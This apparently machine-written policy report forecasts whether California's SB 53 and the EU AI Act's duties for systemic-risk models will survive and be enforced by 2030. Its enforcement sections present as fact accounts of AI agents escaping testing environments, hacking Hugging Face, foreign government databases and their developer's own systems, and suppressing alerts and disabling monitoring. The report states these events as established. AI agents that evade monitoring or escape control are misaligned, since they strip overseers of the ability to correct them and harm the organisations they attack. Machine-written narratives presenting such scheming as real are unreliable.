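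The new president's party would not by itself determine whether Congress overrides SB 53. Under a Republican president and Congress, a freeze on state AI laws would become more likely, but most bills would still need 60 Senate votes. Budget reconciliation would avoid that requirement, but Congress could probably use it only to attach another condition to federal funding, which California could refuse. Under a Democratic president and Congress, a federal minimum that states could exceed would be more likely, although some Democrats and most large developers would still prefer one national rule.

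A bill signed in 2029 might also not take effect by the test date. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act has no delayed start, so it could block SB 53 before federal officials finish writing the framework requirements, which the bill gives them 180 days to do. Another bill might keep state laws in force until the federal rules were ready. If Congress has not acted by the end of 2028, there is perhaps a 10% chance that it will in 2029.

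### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

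The Accord cannot preempt SB 53, because a voluntary agreement is not federal law. Its effect on Congress is uncertain, but it gives Trump a reason to veto a bill, since he can say that the companies are already acting, and hesitant senators a reason to wait. The voluntary commitments that President Biden obtained from AI companies in 2023 did not lead to a statute.

But once the companies that signed the Accord are paying auditors, a legal duty to hire them would cost little more and would bind competitors that had made no promises. A visible breach of the Accord would further strengthen the case for legislation. On balance, the Accord probably makes a federal law slightly less likely while Trump is in office, but makes any law that does pass more likely to center on audits. That would favor replacing state rules over merely freezing them.

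### The executive order

Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force within 30 days. Its sole job is to challenge in court state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy of a "minimally burdensome" national framework. The order suggests arguing that state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt them, but it allows other arguments.

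It also told the commerce secretary to identify burdensome state laws, including any that force developers to disclose information in ways that might violate the First Amendment. SB 53 is an obvious candidate because it is mainly a disclosure law. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state laws, and the Federal Trade Commission was to explain when its ban on deception preempts state laws that make models change truthful answers. This last instruction hardly affects SB 53, which doesn't regulate a model's answers.

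The order gives lawyers and a mission to the task force but no new legal powers. A judge would apply the same Constitution and statutes as before.

### Interstate commerce

The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce between states. Courts have long inferred from this power that states may not discriminate against interstate commerce or burden it too heavily, a rule known as the dormant Commerce Clause. A challenger would argue that SB 53 lets one state dictate how a national industry documents its products.

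The best precedent for California is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). The Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. The justices refused to strike down the law merely because it had large effects outside California. SB 53 treats developers the same wherever they are based, and several of the largest have their headquarters in California.

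Challengers can cite a 2015 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The court struck down the part of a state law that required royalties on art sales taking place entirely outside the state. Challengers could also argue that complying with a patchwork of state rules costs too much for the safety it provides. That argument is weak for now, because Bullock describes the transparency provisions in New York and Illinois as substantially identical to California's, and one set of documents could largely satisfy all three. It would be stronger if the states' rules diverged.

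### Compelled speech

The First Amendment is a greater danger to SB 53, because the law requires companies to publish statements about risk. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), governments may require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement is reasonable. Other compelled speech usually faces a much stricter test. The Supreme Court applied *Zauderer* narrowly in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), a case against California.

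Two Ninth Circuit rulings from 2024 should worry the state. The court ruled against AB 587, California's social media transparency law. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it also blocked a requirement that online companies report on how their services might harm children, holding that the state was making companies give opinions about potential harms. SB 53's summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments could face the same objection.

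SB 53 differs from AB 587 in ways that help California. AB 587 required platforms to report how they defined politically contested categories such as hate speech, while SB 53 requires developers to describe how they test for weapons assistance or loss of control. Developers choose their own thresholds and describe what they do about them, which looks more like a factual account of business practice. x.AI's failed attempt to block California's training-data law also helps the state, though a preliminary ruling by one trial judge carries limited weight.

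In November 2025 the Ninth Circuit temporarily blocked a California law requiring companies to report on climate-related financial risks, but left in place a companion law on emissions data. If courts continue to be more suspicious of required disclosures of risk judgments than of facts, the published risk assessments would be the part of SB 53 most vulnerable to legal challenge, while its incident reports, which record events, would be less vulnerable.

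### Implied preemption

Even without an express preemption clause, federal law displaces a state law if a company cannot obey both, if the state law obstructs Congress's goals, or if Congress has reserved the whole subject for federal regulation. All three arguments require a federal law. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), the Supreme Court said that the enforcement preferences of federal officials do not preempt state law.

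California has already won a similar case over its net neutrality law. The Justice Department and internet providers argued that the law conflicted with the federal decision to deregulate broadband. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit rejected the providers' argument because an agency that had given up its power to regulate could not stop a state from regulating instead. The same reasoning would apply to SB 53, since today's federal approach to AI safety depends heavily on voluntary commitments.

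The administration has used binding powers at least once, in June 2026, when it imposed export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. But a developer can obey such an order and still publish the documents that SB 53 requires, so the two don't obviously conflict. Implied preemption would become a serious threat to SB 53 only if Congress passed a frontier-safety law without saying what happens to state laws, or if an agency with clear authority issued binding rules.

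### Has anyone sued?

There appear to be no reports of the Justice Department or a developer suing over SB 53 itself. A search of every court docket would be stronger evidence, but a challenge to the country's best-known frontier AI law would be hard to miss.

x.AI is the most obvious private challenger, because it has sued over both Colorado's AI Act and California's training-data law. Yet it has complied with SB 53. Bullock describes its framework as cursory and says that California has no realistic way to demand more. A law this cheap to satisfy gives companies little reason to spend money and goodwill fighting it. That could change if the attorney general began to seek large penalties, since a company that the state sues can raise the First Amendment in its defense.

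Who sues would matter too. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court limited injunctions to what the parties in a case need, so a developer that won might get protection only for itself, leaving SB 53 in force for its rivals. A Justice Department suit is a greater threat to the law because relief for the federal government could stop California from enforcing it against anyone. But a new administration might drop the suit, as one did in the net neutrality case.

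There is perhaps a 40% chance that someone brings a serious challenge to SB 53's main duties by the end of 2029. If so, there is about a 15% chance that a court order is blocking those duties on the test date. Multiplying the two gives an overall chance of 6%, with a plausible range of 3% to 10%. Good Judgment Open's 72% forecast counted an order against any part of the law.

### Four scenarios for 1 January 2030

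Congress has an estimated 1%, 25% and 10% chance of acting in the three periods, so the chance that it does not act in any of them is 0.99 × 0.75 × 0.90, or about 67%. Replacement accounts for about half of the remaining 33%, because a Democratic Congress and a president who wants preemption could both accept it as a compromise. A floor is the next most likely outcome, mainly because Democrats could insist on one after an incident or pass one in 2029. The probabilities and ranges in the table are this report's own estimates.

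| Scenario | What happens to SB 53 | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| No federal law on frontier safety or broad preemption | Stays in force, unless California or a court ends it | 67% | 57–77% |
| Federal floor | Stays in force alongside federal duties | 11% | 5–18% |
| Federal replacement | Ends, but similar federal duties apply | 17% | 10–26% |
| Freeze without equal duties | Ends or is suspended | 5% | 2–9% |

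The last row includes a law like the Senate draft if it gave the government power over releases but required no public reports. It also includes a short freeze that was still in effect on the test date.

The probability of a federal floor should rise if the full text of Trahan's updated bill lets states keep stronger laws and Republican sponsors stay on it. If Democratic leaders endorse a version that still overrides SB 53, the probability of replacement could rise to 30% or more. If no bill gets out of committee by mid-2028, the probability in the first row would rise above 80%, because little time would remain before the presidential election.

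SB 53 survives Congress in the first two scenarios, which together have a 78% chance. The 6% risk from the courts reduces that to about 73%, before counting the chance that California itself repeals or weakens the law. The chance that either SB 53 or a federal replacement binds developers is about 90%.

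## Whether California will keep and enforce SB 53

California could repeal SB 53 on its own, with an ordinary bill signed by the governor, but no one in a position to do that appears to be trying. The debate in Sacramento is about how much to add to the act. The bigger danger than repeal is that the state won't enforce it.

### The governor and the attorney general

Kuang (2026) reports in *It's official* that Californians elected Xavier Becerra, a Democrat, to succeed Gavin Newsom as governor. They also re-elected Attorney General Rob Bonta; Law360's *Calif. AG Rob Bonta Wins 2nd Term Over Michael Gates* calls his win decisive. Both terms run from January 2027 to January 2031. Unless one of them leaves early, Becerra will decide whether to sign a repeal and Bonta will decide whether to sue a developer until the test date.

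Becerra was California's attorney general from 2017 to 2021 and sued the first Trump administration more than 100 times, so he is unlikely to give up a state law because the federal government opposes it. It is less clear whether he wants to go further than SB 53. In September Newsom ordered a panel of experts to consider independent audits and an emergency shutoff for AI systems, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). LAist's *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026) reports that neither Becerra nor his Republican opponent would commit to Newsom's guidelines.

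The panel's recommendations, published in November, would make California's rules much stricter. The state would set baseline safety and security standards, whereas SB 53 lets each company write its own, and developers would have to hire independent auditors. Companies would have to report most safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days (Newsweek, *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI*, 2026). State officials could also order the immediate shutdown of a system they considered dangerous (Lost Coast Outpost, *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases*, 2026). Newsom leaves office in January, too soon to sign any of this into law.

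The 2026 legislative session seems to have left SB 53 unchanged. It ended with Newsom's signing deadline on 30 September, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Seven weeks later the panel was still proposing to shorten the original 15-day deadline. There appear to be no reports of a serious repeal attempt.

A stronger law is not certain either. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a tougher bill by SB 53's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, after eight of California's members of Congress intervened. *Artificial intelligence fears and profits play yin-and-yang roles in California politics* (2026), a CalMatters commentary by Dan Walters, gives another reason for caution: the state budget relies on gains in AI stocks. But the same column cites an NBC poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in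 their vote for Congress. Repealing SB 53 would hardly change the companies' profits, so the budget is a better argument against costly new rules than for repeal.

### What the companies want

In 2025 trade associations opposed SB 53 and its New York counterpart. Stateline's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025) quotes Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, who called California's bill "overly prescriptive and burdensome" and its reporting duties vague. NetChoice, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, urged the governor of New York to veto the bill there.

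OpenAI had also opposed SB 53, but on 21 August 2026 it became the first major AI lab to ask for changes that would strengthen the act, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The company wants the act to cover models still in training or testing and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. It also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

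The request came a month after OpenAI revealed that its agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face, when OpenAI had an obvious interest in looking cooperative. The request's definition of a serious incident is also narrow, covering only a model that could get past another company's security and compromise that company's confidential information. The Hugging Face attack would qualify, but an attack by OpenAI's agents on OpenAI's own systems would not. Even so, OpenAI will find it awkward to lobby for repeal the year after publicly asking for a stronger act.

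### How New York and Illinois raise the cost of repeal

New York enacted its RAISE Act in December 2025, on the condition that legislators amend it. The amendment, signed in March 2026, brought the law "neatly into alignment with California", according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. But New York still has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents (72 hours) and allows higher penalties for repeat offenders (up to $3 million), and only California's act protects whistleblowers.

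Illinois based its law on the other two but was the first state to require third-party audits, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*. Other states could pass similar laws. CSIS lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts among the signs of a consensus on published safety frameworks.

If California repealed SB 53 today, the leading developers would still have to write nearly the same documents for New York and Illinois. They would save little money, and California would lose its own incident reports, whistleblower protections and penalties. Companies that dislike these duties therefore have more reason to lobby Congress, which can override all three laws at once, than to lobby Sacramento.

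The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to comply everywhere with the strictest common standard, which would give the three states influence nationwide. If it is right, Illinois's audits could also help California enforce SB 53, provided California can get the findings. If a developer uses one framework for both states, an auditor who finds that it ignored the framework has probably also found a breach of SB 53.

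New York changed its law to match California's, so a weaker SB 53 might also lead New York to relax its own.

### The yearly reviews

From January 2027, SB 53's reports will bring the act back to legislators' attention every year. The Department of Technology must recommend updates based on technological developments, international standards and input from many stakeholders (California Governor's Office, 2025). The attorney general must summarize whistleblower reports, and the Office of Emergency Services must summarize incidents.

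These reviews could lead to a higher computing threshold, particularly as cheaper computing brings smaller companies under the act. A higher threshold would exempt those companies but probably not the top five developers. The timing suits reformers, because a bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, when the two-year period for judging enforcement begins.

Colorado's repeal of its AI Act is the main reason not to assume that SB 53 will survive. But Colorado's act had not taken effect, and it would have burdened thousands of ordinary employers and lenders. SB 53 applies to a handful of very large companies that have already paid most of the cost of complying.

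There is perhaps a 2% chance that California repeals SB 53 outright before the test date, and a further 2% chance that it moves the duties into a new act that counts as a replacement. There is about a 3% chance that the legislature keeps the act but guts it.

### The first year of enforcement

The authorities have not publicly used SB 53's own powers. The evidence so far is in the table.

| Sign | Position in early December 2026 | Does it count as enforcement? |
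|---|---|---|
| Published frameworks | The leading developers have published them, some in much more detail than others | No, it shows compliance |
| Incident reports | Confidential; first yearly summary due in 2027 | No |
| Outside complaints | One prominent complaint, against OpenAI | No |
| Investigations | Formal investigation of OpenAI, with subpoenas | Only if a public demand cites SB 53 |
| Penalties sought | Suit against OpenAI under two older laws | Only if the state alleges a breach of SB 53 |

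In February 2026, a few weeks after the act took effect, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk. The group argued that this rating required OpenAI to protect against the model acting contrary to the company's intentions. OpenAI answered that the requirement applied only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, but conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

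There appear to be no reports that the attorney general acted on the complaint. The dispute exposed a weakness in the act, which holds companies to promises they write themselves. A company can defend itself by pointing to its own unclear wording and then clarify it in the next version.

Finding breaches is also difficult. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the act has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, found that late amendments had narrowed the group of employees the act protects, which makes whistleblowers a weaker source than they would have been under Wiener's early drafts.

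The Hugging Face attack was the first big test of the incident rules, and the state said it did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Most of the act's categories require death, injury or a realized catastrophe, and the hack hurt nobody physically. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later, which did not trigger the act either. Wiener, who had wanted a broader law, told Pho that the narrower version was a mistake.

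A later event looks closer to the reporting threshold. OpenAI said in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, the developer may have to report it to the state even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI's duty to report this event depends on how much the behavior raised catastrophic risk, and whether it filed a report is confidential.

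### The suit against OpenAI

OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July 2026. Bonta soon announced a formal investigation, and he subpoenaed the company at the end of September (California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). He said his office was also monitoring the industry's compliance with "California laws", which could include SB 53.

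Bonta sued on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted it days later. He also alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had left their testing environment.

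Bonta also describes attacks on other targets, including foreign government health databases and OpenAI's own infrastructure, where agents gained administrator-level access. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

A large part of the complaint concerns the investigation. Bonta accuses OpenAI of "stonewalling" and says it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, disputed this, saying that the company had worked constructively with the attorney general and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the dispute yet.

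### Why the state did not sue under SB 53

The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law, California's general statute against "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices, and the state's public nuisance law, which lets officials sue to stop conditions that endanger the public. The caption does not cite SB 53, so the state does not appear to be seeking penalties under that act.

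SB 53 could still enter the case indirectly. The "unlawful" part of the Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff rely on a breach of almost any other statute, so the caption cannot rule out an allegation in the complaint that OpenAI broke SB 53. The complaint's opening paragraphs contain no such allegation, and *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) mentions none. If the state made one, now or in an amended complaint, that should count as enforcement, because the judge would have to decide whether OpenAI had broken SB 53.

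The omission may mean that SB 53 was of little use here. The state had already said the hack fell below the reporting threshold, and the act's transparency reports are due when a company releases a model, but these models were experimental. Bonta also alleges, however, that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, and SB 53 penalizes a large developer for breaking its published framework. If those policies are in the framework, Bonta could have sued under SB 53. His lawyers may have found the framework too vague to prove a breach, and the Midas Project's complaint suggests it could be.

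Another explanation is that the state preferred broader tools, whatever the merits of SB 53. Bonta wants the court to change how OpenAI operates and make it give up profits from the practices he describes, while SB 53's penalty clause provides only for monetary penalties. In June 2026, the Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI over harms to users, including children, also combining an unfair-practices law with public nuisance. Florida has no frontier-safety law it could have used instead.

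This explains why Bonta used the two older laws, but not why he left SB 53 out, since a plaintiff can bring several claims in one suit. The act's narrowness is probably at least part of the reason. The state could still add an SB 53 claim if the court forces OpenAI to hand over more documents and they contain evidence of a breach.

### What each law could cost a developer

| | SB 53 | Unfair Competition Law | Public nuisance |
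|---|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $2,500 per violation | None |
| Court order to change practices | Not in the penalty clause | Yes | Yes, to remove the nuisance |
| Other money | None | Return of money taken from customers | Cost of removing the nuisance |
| Companies covered | Large frontier developers | Any business | Anyone |

The maximum penalty depends on what a court counts as a violation. If it counted each of the 80 losses of control once, the maximum would be $200,000 under the Unfair Competition Law and $80 million under SB 53, assuming each one broke the act.

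If the court instead counted every misleading message that reached a customer, the older law could cost OpenAI far more. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each misleading communication. SB 53 also bans false statements about catastrophic risk, but a company makes such statements in a few public documents, so there are fewer violations to count.

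Public nuisance cases can also be expensive. In 2019, three paint companies agreed to pay $305 million to settle a California case over lead paint in homes. It is uncertain whether a court will treat AI model testing as a nuisance.

The outcome will affect how often the state uses SB 53. If Bonta wins, he and his successors will have a proven alternative that allows larger penalties and covers more companies. If he loses because older laws do not fit AI accidents, legislators will have a strong reason to expand SB 53, and the attorney general will have more reason to rely on it.

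### What Carnegie and AEI recommend

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, calls SB 53 a "critical first step" meant to produce evidence for later policy. It describes a system in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices and government checks what they say. That description is more generous than ARI's, which finds no systematic check in the act. But the report accepts that California still needs to strengthen the system for evaluating models.

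They also want the state to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents, a need the Hugging Face case had just shown, and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Several basic choices remain open, including how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. If the state doesn't settle how detailed frameworks must be, companies can keep defending themselves with vague wording.

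One of the writers, Michael Chen, now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which suggests the state is hiring people who understand the reports it will receive. Another writer has moved to Anthropic and one of the project's advisers has moved to OpenAI, both of which the act regulates.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a center-right think tank, examines all three state laws. Bailey considers mandatory transparency the right place to start because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. His reasoning supports SB 53 but counts against the baseline standards that Newsom's panel proposed. A campaign to repeal SB 53 outright would have few natural allies if even a think tank that is usually skeptical of regulation defends the law's basic approach.

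### The chance that SB 53 is enforced in 2030

Nothing Bonta did in 2026 will count on 1 January 2030, because the test covers only 2028 and 2029, but it is good evidence that he is willing to act. He filed a lawsuit less than four months after OpenAI's disclosure, whereas California took 32 months to announce its first public penalty under its privacy law.

His willingness may not be enough if SB 53 stays as narrow as it is. California has perhaps a 60% chance of strengthening it in time to affect enforcement by 2029. Audits or broader incident reporting would give the attorney general more evidence and more kinds of breach to pursue, and the chance that he publicly uses the act in 2028 or 2029 would then be about 75%. Without them, it would be about 50%. The weighted average is 65%.

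SB 53 also has to remain in force, and the chance that it does is about 90% if Congress has not displaced it. That estimate allows for a 4% chance that California repeals or replaces the act and a 6% chance that a court is blocking it. The table combines these figures. The stricter test requires a lawsuit, a penalty or a settlement based on SB 53, so document demands don't count. The chance of meeting that test is 60% with a stronger act and 35% without one, or 50% on average. All of these numbers are judgments, not published forecasts.

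| Outcome on 1 January 2030, if no federal law has displaced SB 53 | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| In force, with some public use of formal powers based on SB 53 since January 2028 | 59% | 40–75% |
| In force, with a lawsuit, penalty or settlement based on SB 53 since January 2028 | 45% | 25–60% |

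## Whether the EU will keep and enforce its duties for systemic-risk models

The threats to the AI Act's duties for systemic-risk models come from inside the EU, because no higher legislature can override the Act the way Congress could override SB 53. EU lawmakers could change the Act, judges could annul part of it, or the European Commission could leave its powers unused. Lawmakers have already shown that they are willing to change the Act. In July 2026, less than two years after it entered into force, they postponed some of its most important rules.

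### What the 2026 omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI mainly delayed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems. The start date for stand-alone systems, such as software that screens job applicants, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The start date for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The omnibus also simplified paperwork for smaller companies and banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

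The process took about eight months. The Commission proposed the law in November 2025, and negotiators for the Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, reached a deal on 7 May 2026. The Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the first of the original high-risk deadlines.

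The European Union's amending regulation leaves unchanged the articles that classify models, impose the systemic-risk duties, give the Commission its powers over providers and set the fines. Its only change to the chapter on general-purpose models concerns codes of practice. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of national representatives, used to judge together whether a code was adequate, and the Commission could then make the code valid across the EU through a binding act. Now the Commission consults the Board but decides alone, and it can no longer adopt such an act. Providers may still rely on a code that the Commission finds adequate.

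### Why lawmakers spared the model duties

The omnibus's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the start of a law) give two main reasons for delaying the high-risk rules: technical standards were late, and many countries had not set up the authorities that would supervise companies. According to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), only eight of the 27 member states had reported a contact point for market supervision by March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

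Neither problem affects the systemic-risk duties. The voluntary Code of Practice has given companies a way to comply since 2025, and the Commission enforces the duties itself.

Lawmakers did not explain in the recitals why they left the model duties out of the delay, but two reasons are likely. The duties had applied since August 2025, so a delay would have released companies from rules they were already supposed to follow. The duties also fall on a small number of developers, most of them American or Chinese, so delaying them would have done little for the European businesses that the omnibus was meant to help. The high-risk rules, which were delayed, would have burdened thousands of European manufacturers, banks and hospitals.

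In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, called for a two-year pause of both the high-risk rules and the rules for general-purpose models. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier answered that there would be no pause. Four months later the Commission proposed one for the high-risk rules, so its denials are poor evidence of what it will do. But it still did not propose pausing the rules for general-purpose models.

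Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose 2024 competitiveness report inspired much of the EU's drive to simplify its laws, made the same distinction. In September 2025 he called for a pause on the AI Act's high-risk rules but said the Act's first stage had started without major complications.

The timing is also encouraging, because lawmakers decided to keep the model duties before the summer's incidents gave them an obvious reason to. They signed the omnibus on 8 July 2026, about two weeks before OpenAI revealed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face.

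### New powers over products

The omnibus also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for most AI systems made by the same company or corporate group as the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI builds on its own models. For these systems, officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy and seal its records, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover until it complies. The office must also publish its decisions and name the companies.

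These powers apply to AI systems and do not replace the office's powers over models. An inspection of ChatGPT would not count as enforcement of the systemic-risk duties unless the office was also investigating a breach of those duties. But the officials who enforce those duties would be inside the company's offices, where they might find evidence about the underlying model. The drawback is that a small office now has to oversee both systems and models.

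### How the duties could still be lost or weakened

The probabilities in the table are this report's own estimates. The last column says which test a rule would fail.

| Route | Who must agree | Time needed | Chance by 1 January 2030 | Test failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New EU law suspends or repeals the duties | Commission proposes; Parliament and Council approve | 2–12 months | 5% | In force |
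| New EU law frees most leading developers or guts the fines | Same | 2–12 months | 3% | Substance |
| Commission raises the computing threshold above most leading models | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | 6–12 months | 2% | Substance |
| Commission accepts a much softer Code of Practice | Commission, after hearing national representatives | 6–12 months | 25% | None |
| Trade deal with Washington leads to a legal suspension | Same as for a new law | 2–12 months | 1% | In force |
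| Court annuls the duties | EU courts | 2–5 years | 1% | In force |

A second simplification law is the most likely way for the duties to disappear. Only the Commission can propose one. The Parliament can pass it with a simple majority of votes cast, while the Council needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The omnibus took eight months, but lawmakers delayed the sustainability reporting rules in less than seven weeks.

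Alongside the omnibus, the Commission launched a "Digital Fitness Check", a study of the combined burden of the EU's digital laws. If that study leads to a second package, companies will ask for changes to the model rules. Relief for smaller developers seems more likely than repeal, because it would help European companies without exempting the leading American ones. Such relief would leave the duties intact under the substance test.

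**A higher threshold** is quite likely but probably harmless. Leading developers use more computing power every year, so a fixed threshold of 10^25 operations covers more and more models that are well behind the frontier. The Commission can raise it by delegated act after consulting national experts. The Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three. An objection requires a majority of all members in the Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council, so most delegated acts take effect.

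There is perhaps a 35% chance that the Commission raises the threshold before 2030. A tenfold increase would only match SB 53's threshold, which the top developers' newest models should easily exceed. The EU's duties would fail the substance test only if the Commission raised the threshold faster than the leading developers increased their training compute, or if those developers found ways to build top models with much less of it.

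The Commission's power to change the threshold runs until 1 August 2029 and renews automatically for five years unless the Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal about three months before that date. If either did, the current threshold would stay in place, which would keep more companies under the duties.

**A softer Code of Practice** could make the duties much lighter while they still pass all three tests, because the Code contains most of the detail on how to meet them. If a new version included fewer outside evaluations or less detailed reports, the same companies would still face the same legal duties and maximum fines. Forecasters who care about how much safety work companies do need a separate question about the Code.

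Writing a Code is slow. The first took about ten months to draft and came out more than two months after its legal deadline of 2 May 2025. But no elected body has to vote on a Code, so a weaker version would attract less attention than a new law.

**A court ruling** is unlikely to strike down the duties before the test date. The two-month deadline for direct challenges to the Act passed in 2024. A developer could still argue that the duties are invalid when it appeals a fine, or ask a national court to refer the question to the EU's Court of Justice. Meta and TikTok waited about 19 months for the EU's General Court to rule on the fees they pay under the Digital Services Act. If the Commission imposed its first AI Act fine in late 2028, a similar wait would run past the test date.

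Meta and TikTok won that case in September 2025, but only because the Commission had used the wrong type of legal act to set the fees. The court left the fees in place for up to a year while the Commission fixed the mistake. A similar defeat would embarrass the AI Office but would not end the duties.

### Pressure from Washington

A trade concession could weaken enforcement faster than any of these routes. The Commission would need the agreement of the Parliament and the Council to change the Act, but it decides alone whether to open a case or impose a fine. It could therefore be lenient with a company without announcing it.

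The United States has been pushing the EU for concessions on digital rules since at least 2025. In a joint trade statement that August, the two sides promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". In November the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, tied lower tariffs on European steel and aluminum to changes in the EU's digital rules. *Enforcement spotlight* (2025), from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, found that trade negotiations were among the forces already reshaping the EU's enforcement priorities.

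So far, US pressure seems to have delayed fines rather than stopped them. In September 2025 the EU's trade commissioner held up a fine against Google's advertising business during tariff talks, but the Commission imposed the €2.95 billion fine within days. In July 2026 the Commission announced another Google fine of €890 million under its competition rules for large platforms. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price".

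These disputes were about platforms and advertising, where the EU's rules directly threaten the companies' profits. The systemic-risk duties cost the companies less, and they overlap with much of what American developers promised in the White House Accord. Trump would have some difficulty presenting a rule on securing models against theft as an attack on American business. A large fine would be much easier to attack, so trade pressure is more likely to reduce the number and size of fines than to end the duties or stop information requests.

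The pressure could also change in January 2029, when a new US president takes office. Trump will still be president for most of the two-year window for judging enforcement.

### The calendar to 2030

| Date | Event | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| 17 December 2026 | Last EU summit of the year | Leaders had planned to discuss AI development and safety in 2026 |
| April 2027 | French presidential election | Could change the position of one of the Council's largest members |
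| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models released before August 2025 | Ends the last exemption based on a model's age |
| 1 January 2028 | Start of the EU's next long-term budget | Affects the AI Office's staff; the enforcement window also opens |
| 2 August 2028 | Evaluation of the AI Office due | The Commission must assess whether the office has enough powers and resources |
| About 1 May 2029 | Last chance to oppose renewal of the threshold power | Falls before the election |
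| June 2029 | European Parliament election | Little lawmaking from about April to September |
| 2 August 2029 | Review of the whole Act due | May come with a proposal to amend it |
| Late 2029 | Next Commission takes office | New priorities, but little time to pass laws |

*News, Publications and Consultations from the Past Week* (2026), a bulletin from the German internet industry association eco, reports the plan for leaders to discuss AI.

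The timing of the 2029 review will make it hard to change the duties before 2030, even though the review looks like the greatest threat to them. The Parliament will hold its last votes before the election in about April 2029. The new members will spend the summer choosing leaders and filling committees, while the old Commission prepares to leave. Lawmakers rushed through a postponement of the sustainability rules and could do the same for these duties that autumn, but they would need a more urgent reason than a scheduled review.

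Most of the legislative risk therefore falls between early 2027 and early 2029. It would rise again in 2030, when a new Parliament and a new Commission could act on the review. For a forecast to 31 December 2030, the chance that the duties are no longer in force should probably be about 3 percentage points higher.

The August 2027 deadline matters less than it appears because the leading developers will by then have replaced most of the models they were selling in August 2025, and their newer models already face the duties. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, advises companies to work out which of their models are still exempt.

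### The first information requests

The AI Office used its new powers for the first time on 24 August 2026, when it sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, described them to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, a news report in French. The office wanted to know:

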